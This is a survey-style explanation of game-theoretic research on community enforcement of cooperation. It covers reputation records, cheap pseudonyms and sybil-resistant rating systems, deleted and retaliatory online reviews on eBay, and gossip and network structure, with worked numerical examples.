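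Takahashi (2010), in *Community enforcement when players observe partners' past play*, studied first-order records in an infinite population. The simplest rule is to cooperate only if neither you nor your partner has ever defected. A player who defects once loses all later cooperation, which is worth δ/(1−δ). Celiktemur (2011), in *Micro Theory Reading Group*, explains that everyone strictly prefers to follow this rule if δ/(1−δ) lies between g and ℓ. With g = 1 and ℓ = 3, this means a δ between 0.5 and 0.75. More patient players can use Ellison's interleaved games. At δ = 0.9, four games reduce the weight on the next round of the same game to about 0.66, which is within this range.

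### Players who are indifferent

When g is larger than ℓ, the future loss from defecting cannot be both greater than g and less than ℓ, so players cannot strictly prefer both to cooperate with cooperators and to punish defectors. Takahashi gets around this by making players always indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

Each player has a score between 0 and 1, which anyone can work out from that player's past actions. A player's partners cooperate with a probability equal to that player's score. Take g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9, and suppose Ann's score is 1. It stays at 1 if she cooperates and falls to 0.89 if she defects. Defecting gains her 1 today, but from the next period she can expect to earn 0.11 less per period, a loss worth 1.11 next period and 1 today. Both choices are therefore worth the same to her, and this holds at every score. From 0.89, a second defection would lower her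 score to 0.79, while cooperating would raise it to 0.90.

Since Ann loses nothing either way, she is willing to cooperate with Cat, whose score is high, and to defect more often against Dan, whose score is low. Her partners act on her score and ignore their own, so her score V is the chance that a partner will cooperate. She gains Vg + (1−V)ℓ by defecting, and the scoring rule can make the loss from a mark exactly equal to that gain, whatever g and ℓ are, provided δ is at least g/(1+g) and at least ℓ/(1+ℓ). For the parcel swap, δ must be at least 0.5. The population can be any size.

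Indifferent players, however, have no reason to look up a partner's record. Awaya (2014) points out in *Community enforcement with observation costs* that Takahashi's result fails if looking up a partner's past has any cost, and restores the result by letting partners talk to each other. Celiktemur also reports that after a group of people defect by mistake in Takahashi's model, cooperation gradually recovers if g is less than ℓ but dies out if g is greater.

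### A few people who ignore incentives

Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, found a more serious problem. In their model, each player sees k of the partner's past actions, drawn at random. A tiny share of players follow fixed rules whatever the payoffs, such as defecting half the time.

In Takahashi's equilibria, a partner's record does not predict what that partner will do next. Once a few people defect out of habit, however, a partner with a bad record may well defect again. Ann's gain from defecting is then close to g against a partner with a clean record and closer to ℓ against one with a bad record. The mark she receives for defecting lowers her future payoff by the same amount in both cases, so she cannot be indifferent between cooperating and defecting in both unless g equals ℓ.

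If g is greater than ℓ, Ann gains most by defecting against partners with good records. People with bad records therefore receive at least as much cooperation as people with good ones, and someone who always defects does better than anyone else. Heller and Mohlin prove that everyone defects in the only equilibrium, however many of a partner's past actions players see. The proof assumes that players respond only to those actions, and not to the date or their own experience. Without that assumption, Heller and Mohlin show only that full cooperation is impossible.

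If g is less than ℓ and players see at least two of a partner's past actions, they can sustain cooperation in essentially only one way. Everyone cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two or more. After seeing exactly one, some players defect and others cooperate.

For example, let g = 1, ℓ = 3 and k = 2, and suppose the few people with fixed rules toss a coin in every match to decide whether to cooperate. In equilibrium, one in six ordinary players defects after seeing a single defection. Each defection appears in two later partners' samples on average, and each partner who responds by defecting lowers the original defector's payoff by 1 + ℓ = 4. A defection therefore reduces the player's expected future payoff by 2 × 1/6 × 4, or about 1.33.

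| Defections seen | Chance that the partner defects | Gain from defecting | Cost of the mark | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 0 | 1 | 1.33 | Cooperate |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1.33 | 1.33 | Either |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1.33 | Defect |

If nobody reacted to a single defection, players could defect occasionally without being punished. If more than half of the players reacted, each defection would lead to more than one further defection, and defection would spread through the population. When players see only one past action, cooperation requires g to be at most 1 and less than ℓ.

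In the borderline case, where g equals ℓ, many strategies can support cooperation, including ones like Dilmé's and Takahashi's. But Heller and Mohlin find that none of them is evolutionarily stable.

### When more information hurts

Heller and Mohlin also let players see what past opponents did to the partner. Cooperation is then possible only if g is less than (1+ℓ)/2. With g = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.5, the limit is 0.75, so cooperation is possible with the extra information but not with first-order records alone. With g = 2.5 and ℓ = 3, the limit is 2, so the extra information prevents cooperation that first-order records would support.

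The same limit applies if players see only whether a past match ended in conflict, not who caused it. A cheat gains g and loses 1+ℓ from each later defection the cheating provokes. If g is more than half of 1+ℓ, each conflict must provoke, on average, more than half a defection against the cheat to deter cheating. But the victim's record shows the same conflict, so the victim faces as many defections. Each defection then leads to more than one further defection, and cooperation collapses.

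Cooperation is possible in every prisoner's dilemma if players see only what their partner did to people who cooperated. Players can then protect themselves by defecting against defectors without damaging their records, because future partners do not see those defections.

### Newcomers and tolerable marks

Heller and Mohlin's players live forever, whereas Clark and colleagues let players enter and leave, and the probability of staying for another period serves as δ. They look for steady states, in which each person's record keeps changing but the share of people with each kind of record stays the same. Newcomers with blank records replace those who leave.

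Even honest people collect marks through errors, so a rule that punished the first mark would soon exclude almost everyone. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect reciprocity with simple records*, study rules under which people lose their partners' cooperation only after a certain number of marks. With long lives and few errors, these rules can support cooperation only if g is less than ℓ/(1+ℓ), and the share of cooperators can then be anything from g to ℓ/(1+ℓ). With g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3, at most 75% of people cooperate.

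The upper limit comes from people who are one mark away from exclusion. When such a person meets a defector, defecting back would bring the last mark. If a share μ of the population are cooperators, the person can expect μ/(1−μ) more cooperative dealings before meeting another defector. If those dealings were worth more than ℓ, the loss from cooperating with a defector, the person would rather cooperate, and the rule would break down.

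In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark and colleagues remove this limit with interleaved games and ask when first-order records can support almost full cooperation. They require everyone to strictly prefer following the rule. They also require equilibria to be coordination-proof, meaning that two partners never defect against each other when both would gain by cooperating and neither would then want to cheat. Almost full cooperation is possible if g is less than both 1 and ℓ, or if ℓ is greater than g + g². Otherwise everybody defects. So ℓ must exceed 0.9 when g = 0.9, 2 when g = 1, and 3.75 when g = 1.5.

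The jump at g = 1 arises because a different kind of player becomes necessary. Most cooperators cooperate only with partners who will do the same. "Supercooperators" cooperate with everyone, including people who will cheat them. Let P and S be the shares of these two kinds. Two conditions must hold:

- **S(1+g) < 1.** A lifelong defector earns 1+g from each supercooperator and nothing from anyone else. If this came to 1 or more, newcomers would choose to defect all their lives.
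- **P + S(ℓ−g) > g.** Honest people collect marks by meeting defectors, and each mark must cost at least g to deter cheating. These costs must not leave a person with the best possible record worse off than the average member of the population.

Without supercooperators, the second condition becomes P > g, which is impossible when g is at least 1. With supercooperators, the left-hand side can rise to just under ℓ/(1+g), when S is close to 1/(1+g) and everyone else is an ordinary cooperator. This exceeds g only if ℓ > g + g².

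In the equilibria that Clark and colleagues construct, supercooperators are people one mark away from permanent exclusion. They have so much to lose that they would rather be cheated than defect. Because they collect marks more slowly, fewer people become permanent defectors, and other cooperators meet defectors less often.

With g = 2 and ℓ = 3, Heller and Mohlin find that cooperation is possible, while Clark and colleagues find that it is not. The results are compatible because Heller and Mohlin allow players to be indifferent after seeing one defection.

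The difficulty largely disappears if people can refuse to deal with a partner. Refusing someone who would have cooperated brings no profit, so a refusal need not count against a person's record. Clark and colleagues show that people can then punish by refusing to deal, and first-order records support cooperation. They connect this result to a dispute about human evolution. Boyd, Bowles, Gintis and others argue that people must care about fairness for its own sake, partly because punishment is hard to distinguish from cheating. Baumard and Guala reply that people mostly avoid cheats instead of punishing them, which raises no such problem.

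### Lenders with short memories

Many records expire. In *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, Bhaskar and Thomas (2019) study lending when lenders see only a borrower's recent history. The lender decides whether to lend and the borrower then decides whether to repay, so only the borrower can cheat.

Suppose lenders see the last five periods and plan to refuse anyone who has defaulted in that time. If a borrower last defaulted exactly five periods ago, her default will drop off the record next period. If she gets a loan now, repaying it will leave her with a clean record, and defaulting will shut her out for five periods. A borrower with a clean record faces the same choice and repays, so she would repay too. Lenders can therefore profit by lending to her, which shortens the exclusion to four periods. The same argument then applies to someone who defaulted four periods ago,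 and so on until nobody is excluded. Borrowers then have no reason to repay, so lenders stop lending. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that trust fails in every equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs.

Lending can survive if lenders see less of a borrower's record. If they can see only whether a borrower has defaulted in the last five periods, they cannot tell a borrower whose default is about to drop off the record from one who defaulted last period. The recent defaulter has little reason to repay a new loan, because another default would prolong her exclusion by only one period. If enough of the borrowers with a default on record are recent defaulters, lenders will refuse to lend to any of them.

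### When honest deals fail

The models so far have assumed that errors are rare, but in ordinary trade a deal often goes wrong even when both sides mean well. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, suppose that a match succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate and always fails if either defects. Before playing, people see their partner's past successes and failures, but not who was to blame. Mutual cooperation still gives each partner an average payoff of 1, after allowing for failures.

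In one model, a tolerant version of contagion is the best a community can do in a coordination-proof equilibrium. Newcomers start as cooperators, who cooperate with one another and defect against defectors. When a cooperator's match fails, a random draw determines whether they remain a cooperator, as they usually do, or become a permanent defector.

The highest possible share of cooperators, μ, follows from a short calculation. Let L be what a failure costs a cooperator on average in later dealings. Cheating another cooperator raises the chance of failure by p, so honesty requires pL to be at least g. A cooperator earns μ per period on average, and the match fails with probability 1 − pμ. Allowing for the cost of failures, a cooperator's average payoff over a lifetime is therefore at most μ − (1 − pμ)L. It cannot be less than the average payoff of a newcomer, which is μ², because both partners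 cooperate in a share μ² of matches. Setting L to its minimum, g/p, gives

μ − (1 − pμ)g/p ≥ μ².

The largest μ that satisfies this is

μ = (1+g)/2 + √(((1+g)/2)² − g/p),

and welfare, the average payoff in the population, is μ². If the expression under the root is negative, or if g is 1 or more, nobody cooperates. In a fixed pair, a failure between cooperators happens only through bad luck, with probability 1 − p, so the best average payoff is 1 − (1−p)g/p.

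With p = 0.8, the best average payoffs are:

| g | Fixed pair | Community | Community where people can refuse a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 |

Cooperation in the community collapses when g is about 0.38. Just below that point, welfare is still about one half.

Noise hurts a community more than a fixed pair. In a fixed pair, cooperation ends only after the partners' own bad luck, but in a community a cooperator's match also fails whenever the partner is a defector. At g = 0.2, more than a quarter of the failures on cooperators' records come from meeting defectors. Some of these cooperators then become defectors and add failures to other people's records.

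Letting players refuse a partner (last column) stops this spread, because a refused meeting does not count as a failure. The community still does worse than the fixed pair, because both partners in a match need good records.

Patience beyond a modest level does not raise the community's payoff. At g = 0.2 and p = 0.8, the community reaches its best payoff of 0.87 once δ is about 0.22. At δ = 0.99, about one failure in 340 should turn a cooperator into a defector. That fraction would be even smaller for more patient players, but the share of cooperators would stay the same.

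These limits depend on the equilibrium being coordination-proof. Without that requirement, everyone could cooperate except when two defectors meet. Nobody's record would then suffer from meeting a defector, and Fudenberg and Wolitzky show that for small g a community can do as well as a fixed pair. But two defectors who met would both gain by agreeing to cooperate, and if they did, becoming a defector would no longer be a punishment.

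### Small stakes

A community lets people deal with specialists, which a fixed pair cannot do. Suppose this makes every dealing 10% more valuable. With p = 0.8 and g = 0.2, the community then yields about 0.955 and the fixed pair 0.95. At g = 0.3, the community yields only 0.83, compared with 0.925 for the pair.

In Fudenberg and Wolitzky's model, whether people do better to trade within the wider community or with a long-standing partner depends on how often honest deals fail and how tempting it is to cheat, whereas economists usually explain small circles of trade by impatience. If cheating is relatively more tempting when more is at stake, people should rely on the community for small favours, such as advice or a job recommendation, and on long-standing partners for large deals. Economists commonly make this assumption about temptation, but Fudenberg and Wolitzky know of no direct evidence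 for it.

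## Fresh names, withheld records and dishonest ratings

In the models of marks and lending, a record stays with its owner and is complete and true. Online, someone who cheats can open a new account in a minute, pay a customer to withdraw a complaint, or frighten a trading partner into not complaining.

### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who joined an online chat room for people with eating disorders and invented a disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy. When the members found out, they drove her away. She then turned up in other groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and was last heard claiming to be dying of AIDS. Because she could always come back as a stranger, no group could treat her worse than it treated newcomers.

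In Friedman and Resnick's model, strangers meet at random and play the prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1. Everyone can look up the whole history of every name. Each period, newcomers replace a share α of the players, so 1 − α serves as δ. A player can take a new name at any time for free, and then looks like a newcomer.

If names were permanent, players could sustain cooperation by defecting for one period against anyone who had just cheated. If players can change names freely, Ann can cheat, take a new name and find partners who cooperate with her again. Punishing everyone, permanently or temporarily, fails in a large population because someone errs in almost every period and triggers the punishment.

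Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues." Two veterans cooperate when they meet, as do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability q, as determined by a public random number.

Suppose 10% of players leave each period. If Ann, a veteran, cheats, she gains 1. With probability 0.9 she is still there in the next period, under a new name. Nine times out of ten she then meets a veteran, and if dues are collected she earns −1 instead of 1. Otherwise she meets a newcomer, from whom she could have collected dues as a veteran, and forgoes the extra 1. Her expected loss is

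0.9 × q × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1) = 1.71q.

A q of about 0.585 therefore just deters her.

Each time a veteran collects dues, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, a net loss of 1. In any period, 9% of players are veterans facing a newcomer, and 58.5% of those defect, so the average payoff is about 0.947 instead of 1. For very large populations and rare mistakes, the average payoff is 1 − α/(2−α), which gives 0.889 at δ = 0.8 and 0.995 at δ = 0.99. Over a lifetime, the loss is about half the value of one honest deal, and it does not grow with the size of the community, unlike the damage from habitual defectors in an anonymous population.

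Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population with occasional mistakes and α below 0.3, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one in which veterans defect against newcomers. A good name is worth keeping only if veterans expect sufficiently higher payoffs than newcomers on average. Defecting against newcomers is the least wasteful way to create that gap, because veterans recover part of what newcomers lose. The community would waste less if veterans did this only after periods in which somebody had cheated, but mistakes cause defections in almost every period, and one more defection barely changes the total.

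Dues take various forms in practice. Friedman and Resnick report that when strangers swapped cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send his card first. Suspicion can also drive honest people away. After a girl told invented stories to a support group for parents of premature babies, the group began checking that members really were such parents, and the atmosphere put some newcomers off.

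### Relationships that start small

A similar problem arises when two people can deal with each other for as long as they like, but either can leave and find a new partner who knows nothing about the past. If partners trusted each other fully from the start, a cheat could swindle one after another. Friedman and Resnick compare the dues in their model to the solution in models by Ghosh and Ray, Kranton, and Watson, where starting again has to leave a player worse off. Often the partners begin with low stakes and raise them as trust grows.

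For example, let g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.9, and suppose that the first two deals with any new partner are 40% of the normal size. Someone who cheats on a full-sized deal gains 1 but must then make two small deals with a new partner. Each is worth 0.6 less than a full-sized deal, so the loss in present value is 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.81), or 1.03, which exceeds the gain. Cheating on the first small deal gains 0.4 but delays the first full-sized deal by one period, for a loss of 0.6 × 0.81, or 0.49. With only one small deal at the start, the loss from cheating on a full-sized deal could never exceed 0.9, so people would cheat.

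The small deals serve the same purpose as dues paid to veterans, but Friedman and Resnick conclude that they are less efficient. Both partners forgo the gains from full-sized trade, and neither receives what the other gives up. The victim of a cheat also has to start again with a new partner, whereas a veteran in their model keeps her good reputation whatever her partner does.

### Fees and single names

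An entry fee is a more direct kind of dues. If the community divides the fees among its members, people who stay for an average time get their money back, so nothing is wasted. But a fee hurts some people more than others. In Friedman and Resnick's example, 10% of players leave each period, and money matters a hundredth as much to some rich players as it does to the poor. Deterring a rich player from cheating for a gain of 1 would take a fee of about 111, but a poor player can expect to earn only 10 in a lifetime of honest dealing and so would never join.

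Friedman and Resnick preferred to let people commit to a single name. An intermediary would issue each person one certified name per community, and members would defect against anyone without one. The intermediary could certify a name without learning whose it is by using a blind signature, a cryptographic method that works like signing a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The signature goes through to the letter inside, which the signer never sees. A cheat could not return under another certified name, and patients in a support group could stay anonymous.

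Someone still has to decide how widely a name should apply. If each person had one name across the whole internet, a cheat's bad reputation would follow them everywhere, but a comment made in an Alcoholics Anonymous group would also follow its author.

### One person, many names

Someone who runs many names at once can also use them to rate himself. Computer scientists call the invented identities "sybils." Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation system can resist them. Traupman, another computer scientist, calls a system symmetric if relabelling the participants leaves their reputations unchanged, so that scores depend only on who rated whom and how, and no participant has a special status.

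Rating systems that look only at the pattern of ratings fail when one person can open many accounts. Suppose 1,000 people have rated one another and Bob has the best score. Ann opens 1,000 accounts and has them rate one another exactly as the real people did. One of these accounts has the same position among the fakes as Bob has among the real people, so the system must give both the same score. Ann can then trade with a reputation as good as Bob's without having dealt honestly with anyone.

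Cheng and Friedman also found that some asymmetric systems can resist sybils. These systems calculate each score from one person's point of view, by following chains of ratings outward from that person. For example, if each rating is a pipe whose width is the amount of trust, Ann's score in Cat's eyes can be the amount of water that could flow from Cat to Ann. If the real people's ratings of Ann add up to 3, her score is at most 3. Water can reach her fake identities only through her, so none of them can score more than she does, however highly they rate one another.

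A hundred fakes with a score of 3 each could still cheat a hundred people, so the system also has to limit the total trust that Ann and her fakes can use. The system can't help honest newcomers, who score zero until someone already trusted vouches for them.

### Reviews that disappear

Friedman and Resnick's players can discard a record only as a whole. In Pei's (2024) *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, players can delete single entries, as restaurants do when they bribe customers to withdraw bad reviews from Yelp. After each match, a player decides whether to keep the new entry about his own action. Later partners see the entries that remain, but not how many matches he has played or when, so they don't notice missing entries.

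A player can therefore defect, delete the evidence and begin the next period with the same record as before. Since his prospects never get worse, he will cooperate only if doing so improves them, and there is a limit to how much they can improve. With g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.95, cooperating lowers his payoff today by at least 1, so each time he cooperates, his average future payoff must rise by at least 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. That average is at least 0, because he can always defect, and at most 2. He will therefore cooperate at most about 38 times in his life, which is less than 0.4% of the time if he lives for 10,000 periods.

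Pei proves that for any fixed degree of patience, players almost always defect if they live long enough. Very short lives don't sustain cooperation either, because a player who will soon be gone has little reason to earn better treatment. Longer lives raise δ, which in most models of repeated games can only help cooperation, but here they also fill the population with old players who have nothing left to gain.

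Whether lives of intermediate length allow any cooperation depends on g and ℓ. A player with the best possible record always defects, because he keeps that record whatever he does. The record is worth earning only if others cooperate with him more than with people who have worse records. If g is at most ℓ, defecting is at least as tempting against a defector as against a cooperator, so anyone willing to cooperate with him would be willing to cooperate with everybody. A good record then brings no extra cooperation, and nobody cooperates. This holds in every equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs, the test Bhaskar and Thomas applied to lending.

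If g is greater than ℓ, a player gives up less by cooperating with someone certain to defect than with someone likely to cooperate, and a seniority system can work. Seniors, who have cooperated at least once, defect against everyone. Juniors, who have never cooperated, always cooperate with seniors and sometimes with one another.

Suppose g = 1.5 and ℓ = 1, lives last five periods on average, and players give the next period a weight of 0.99 if they survive. About 23% of people are then juniors, who cooperate with other juniors 29% of the time, and about 19% of all moves are cooperative. Each person cooperates at most once. If lives average more than about 150 periods, there are too few juniors to make seniority worth cooperating for.

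This reverses the finding for complete records of a player's own actions, which support cooperation more readily when g is less than ℓ. Pei shows that even in the favorable case, cooperation has an upper limit below 100% that holds however patient the players are.

The same reasoning implies that a seller who can delete bad reviews will never supply good products if buyers are more willing to spend when quality is high. Many restaurants still serve good food, but Pei's result requires deletion to be cheap, and some customers presumably refuse the bribe. It also requires that buyers cannot easily see when reviews were written. Pei suggests that platforms show only the average rating from the last six months, because a seller who stopped earning good reviews would soon have none. Showing the last 20 reviews, whatever their age, would not help, since a seller could keep those 20 by deleting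 everything new.

Seniority also breaks down if people can easily invent good entries. In the prisoner's dilemma, Pei's result requires that a player lose more by faking an entry than by cooperating. He considers this plausible because most reviewers write to inform others or to reward and punish sellers, and it would be harder to persuade them to lie than to keep quiet.

### Ratings given in fear

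Ratings can also mislead because raters fear retaliation. Under eBay's original system, buyer and seller rated each other, and each rating appeared immediately. In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) analysed 700,000 eBay transactions from seven countries in 2006 and 2007 and found strong signs that sellers retaliated against bad ratings.

About 70% of traders left a rating. If buyers and sellers had decided independently, both would have done so in 49% of transactions, but they did in 64%. Sellers usually waited for the buyer to go first. The seller had rated second in more than 85% of the cases where both ratings were negative or neutral, or where the traders later withdrew them. Sellers who left a negative rating typically did so 0.8 days after a negative rating from the buyer, but three days after a positive one. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.88 when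 the seller went second and only 0.35 when the buyer did. Dissatisfaction on both sides could explain some correlation, but not why it was so much higher when the seller went second.

Buyers had reason to keep quiet about bad transactions, especially since many of them also sold on eBay and needed good ratings themselves. Two thirds of the users in one of the samples had a perfect record. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood, based partly on who left no rating, that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions. In Bolton and colleagues' American sample, buyers left a neutral or negative rating in only about 1% of transactions.

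The two samples differ, and a mildly dissatisfied buyer has not necessarily been cheated. But if only one victim in 20 reports being cheated, a bad mark has to cost the seller 20 times as much to deter cheating as it would if every victim reported.

Bolton and colleagues considered two remedies for eBay. One was to hide each side's rating until both had submitted theirs or the deadline had passed. MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian site, already did this. The table compares MercadoLivre with two other eBay sites.

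| Site | Buyers who left a rating | Share of buyers' ratings that were not positive | Correlation between the two sides' decisions to rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay, United States | 75% | 1.4% | 0.60 |
| eBay, Germany | 77% | 1.9% | 0.62 |
| MercadoLivre, Brazil | 71% | 18.7% | 0.18 |

Brazilian buyers may have had more to complain about, such as problems with the post. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for work, offers a cleaner comparison because it changed its rules. When it began hiding ratings in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, though the average rating hardly changed and programmers received fewer ratings.

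The other remedy was to let buyers leave an extra rating that the seller could not answer. Fewer people may bother to rate under this design. On Amazon's German site, where in practice only buyers rated, they rated about 40% of transactions. To separate the effects of the rules from differences between the sites, Bolton and colleagues also simulated a market in the laboratory. They report that changing how ratings flow through the system can make them more accurate and increase trust and the gains from trade.

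eBay chose the extra rating and introduced it in spring 2007, alongside the old system. In 2008 it went further and stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers.

This removed the most obvious means of retaliation, but ratings stayed high. Pei cites a 2015 study by Nosko and Tadelis, which found that well under 1% of eBay reviews were negative, although a survey showed that a much larger share of buyers were dissatisfied and had complained to customer service. In 2016, Tadelis reported that sellers were also bribing and harassing customers who left bad reviews, and that this had seriously biased online ratings.

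## Gossip and social networks

Where no platform collects ratings, people still warn one another about cheats. Sugaya and Wolitzky study this kind of talk in *Communication and Community Enforcement*. Their players recognise their partners, and a few players always defect. Without talk, cooperation fails once (1−δ)N is large. If partners talk before they play, they can cooperate as long as (1−δ) log N is small, which is also the condition for contagion to sustain cooperation when no one always defects.

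### One move per period

A community can deter Ann only if her behaviour changes what other people see. A partner's move is only one bit of information, so it cannot depend much on each of 1,000 people.

Suppose 1,000 people vote and the majority wins. The result is one bit, and a single ballot decides it with a probability of about 1/√1000, or 3%. No other way of condensing 1,000 independent choices into one bit gives people noticeably more influence on average. With N voters and k bits, the best method is to divide the voters into k groups that each decide one bit. A ballot then matters with a probability of about √(k/N).

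After ten periods, Cat has seen ten of other people's moves, so whether a typical resident is a habitual defector can change the probability of anything in her experience by only about 10%. Sugaya and Wolitzky add up this influence over time, giving later periods less weight, and find that the average deterrent shrinks in proportion to 1/√((1−δ)N).

### Sharing blacklists

In their simplest solution, each player keeps a blacklist of people who have defected against an ordinary player. Partners merge their lists before they play, then defect against anyone listed. In a town of 1,000, a blacklist takes one bit per resident to record who is listed, so one conversation can carry about 1,000 bits.

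Suppose Ann cheats Bob. Bob tells his next partner, both of them tell their next partners, and the number of people who know roughly doubles each period. Ann keeps quiet, but this barely slows the news. If she cheats everyone she meets, she finds about ten victims before the whole town knows. With g = 1 and δ = 0.99, cheating is worth about 18 to her, as it was under contagion, while honesty is worth nearly 100.

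Under contagion, the whole town suffered for Ann's offence, whereas here only she does. If ten residents are habitual defectors, they cheat about 100 people in total before everyone has listed them, so roughly one honest resident in ten is cheated once. Under contagion, the same ten would have ended all cooperation within two weeks.

The number of people who have heard a piece of news can at most double each period. Even so, if the world's 8 billion people met and talked in random pairs, a rumour would reach nearly everyone in about 33 periods, and cheating would be worth about 56 at δ = 0.99. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that people don't have to talk to their trading partners. Frequent conversations with anyone are enough to sustain cooperation, provided people also trade often.

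The blacklist strategy is only approximately an equilibrium. Bob might hear so many blacklisted names that he concludes he and Dan are the only ordinary players left. He could then cooperate only with Dan, whom he meets once in 999 periods on average, so he should cheat Dan even though nobody has blacklisted him. This is very unlikely, but players who worry about what others believe may stop cooperating long before it happens.

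Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct an exact equilibrium, in which players cooperate only after learning that enough of the others are ordinary. Players excuse someone who defected because he had not yet learned this. Each report includes the names of everyone who passed it on, as in "Cat heard from Bob that Dan cheated Eve on Tuesday." Players judge Dan only on reports that did not pass through him. Sugaya and Wolitzky caution against reading these strategies as a literal description of behavior.

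Under the simple blacklist rule, Bob's list affects only how others treat third parties, so he has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. A small grudge could therefore lead him to list an honest person. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that economists still know little about how well such systems work when people make malicious reports. Barron and Guo (2021) show in *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* that cooperation can be completely undermined when an employee can shirk and then demand pay by threatening to tell future employees that the employer cheated.

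### Information per head

Under random matching, everyone sees their partner's move, so the community as a whole has plenty of information. But each person holds a different piece of it, and gossip brings the pieces together. Other groups have too little information to begin with. For example, a thousand farms that share a river may know only how polluted it is.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) show in *Repeated Games with Many Players* that mistakes make the size of such a group matter. Suppose a public signal reports only whether everybody cooperated. If nobody makes mistakes, this signal is enough for a group of any size, because one defection always changes it. If each of 1,000 people defects by mistake 1% of the time, the signal reports a defection in all but about one period in 23,000, so a deliberate defection almost never changes it.

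For a given δ, the number of bits the group needs per period grows in proportion to N. If the signal can carry C bits, cooperation is impossible when (1−δ)N/C is large. Random audits use those bits almost as efficiently as possible, and they can sustain cooperation if (1−δ)N log N/C is small.

A simple calculation shows why audits must grow with the group. With g = 1 and δ = 0.99, permanent exclusion costs a cheat 99, so a 1% chance of an audit is roughly enough to deter cheating. This takes about ten audits per period in a town of 1,000 and about 100 in a town of 10,000. (The calculation ignores honest mistakes, which would require milder penalties and more audits.)

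Punishing everyone when the number of people who seem to have cheated passes a limit works far less well. If the limit is close to the usual number of mistakes, the group keeps punishing everyone because of them. If it is far above that number, one more person's cheating almost never triggers the punishment. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that such punishments fail unless 1/(1−δ) is exponentially large compared with N.

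They observe that large groups do tend to single out offenders. The Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers, monitors each member's sales. It can search the sugar shacks of members who break its rules and impound their syrup, and those members may eventually lose their farms.

### Who sees whom

So far, everyone has been equally likely to meet everyone else. In a fixed network, people deal with the same neighbours and watch the same people. This does not change the condition for cooperation if everybody sees everything and all dealings are alike. Someone with five partners then has five times as much to gain by cheating them all and five times as much to lose, so the condition is still δ ≥ g/(1+g), as for one pair.

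Having several partners helps when the dealings differ. At δ = 0.6, a pair can cooperate if the gain from cheating, g, is at most 1.5. Suppose Ann has one kind of dealing with g = 0.5 and another with g = 2. If the two are enforced separately, cooperation survives only in the first. If cheating in either ends both, Ann would gain 2.5 in total from cheating in both but lose 3, so cooperation survives in both.

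Having several partners also matters when news takes time to spread. In a model Wolitzky published in 2013, each player chooses how much effort to make for the common good. Player i's effort lowers their own payoff by aᵢ and gives every other player a benefit f(aᵢ), which rises with effort at a decreasing rate. A network determines who can see whose effort. Under a contagion strategy, players make their agreed effort until they see somebody fall short, and then permanently stop making any effort.

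If player i stops working, she saves aᵢ in every period, worth aᵢ/(1−δ) in total. A player who is d links away finds out after d periods and stops too, which costs her f(aⱼ) in every period from then on, worth δᵈf(aⱼ)/(1−δ) today. The highest effort she will make is therefore the one at which the saving equals the sum of these losses:

aᵢ = Σ δ^d(i,j) f(aⱼ),

where the sum covers all other players j, and d(i,j) is the number of links between i and j.

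Take four players with f(a) = √a and δ = 0.5. In a star, Ann sees Bob, Cat and Dan and they see her, but they do not see one another. If h is Ann's effort and b is the effort of each of the others, the equations are

h = 1.5√b and b = 0.5√h + 0.5√b.

Ann is one link from everybody. Bob is one link from Ann and two from Cat and Dan, so Cat and Dan's effort gives him half as much incentive as it gives Ann. The solution is h = 1.63 and b = 1.18. The table compares the star with a ring, where everyone sees two others, and with a group where everyone sees everyone else.

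| Network | Ann's effort | Effort of each of the others | Ann's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1.63 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 2.27 |
| Ring | 1.56 | 1.56 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Everyone sees everyone | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Ann, at the centre of the star, works hardest and gets the lowest payoff, because if she slacked she would lose everyone else's effort sooner than any other player would. Wolitzky shows that more central players make at least as much effort as less central ones, at any δ and for any f of this kind. A more central player has more people within every distance, who themselves have more people within every distance, and so on.

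He also proves that no Nash equilibrium supports higher average effort from anyone, provided everybody knows who can see whom. Contagion is therefore the strongest threat. In Ellison's setting, the community could soften the punishment without losing cooperation when players were patient, but when people choose how much effort to make, any softening lowers the effort they are willing to make.

### Why cliques do well

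Ali and Miller asked in 2013 which network supports the most cooperation if nobody can have more than a given number of neighbours. In their model, neighbours meet at random moments and help only each other. The best network is a set of separate cliques, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else.

Suppose each person has two neighbours and each linked pair meets about once a day. In a triangle, if Ann cheats Bob, Bob will meet Cat within a day or so, and Cat will then stop cooperating with Ann. In a ring of 100 people where Ann's neighbours are also Bob and Cat, Cat will go on cooperating with Ann for about 98 days, because the breakdown in cooperation has to pass along 98 links to get from Bob to Cat.

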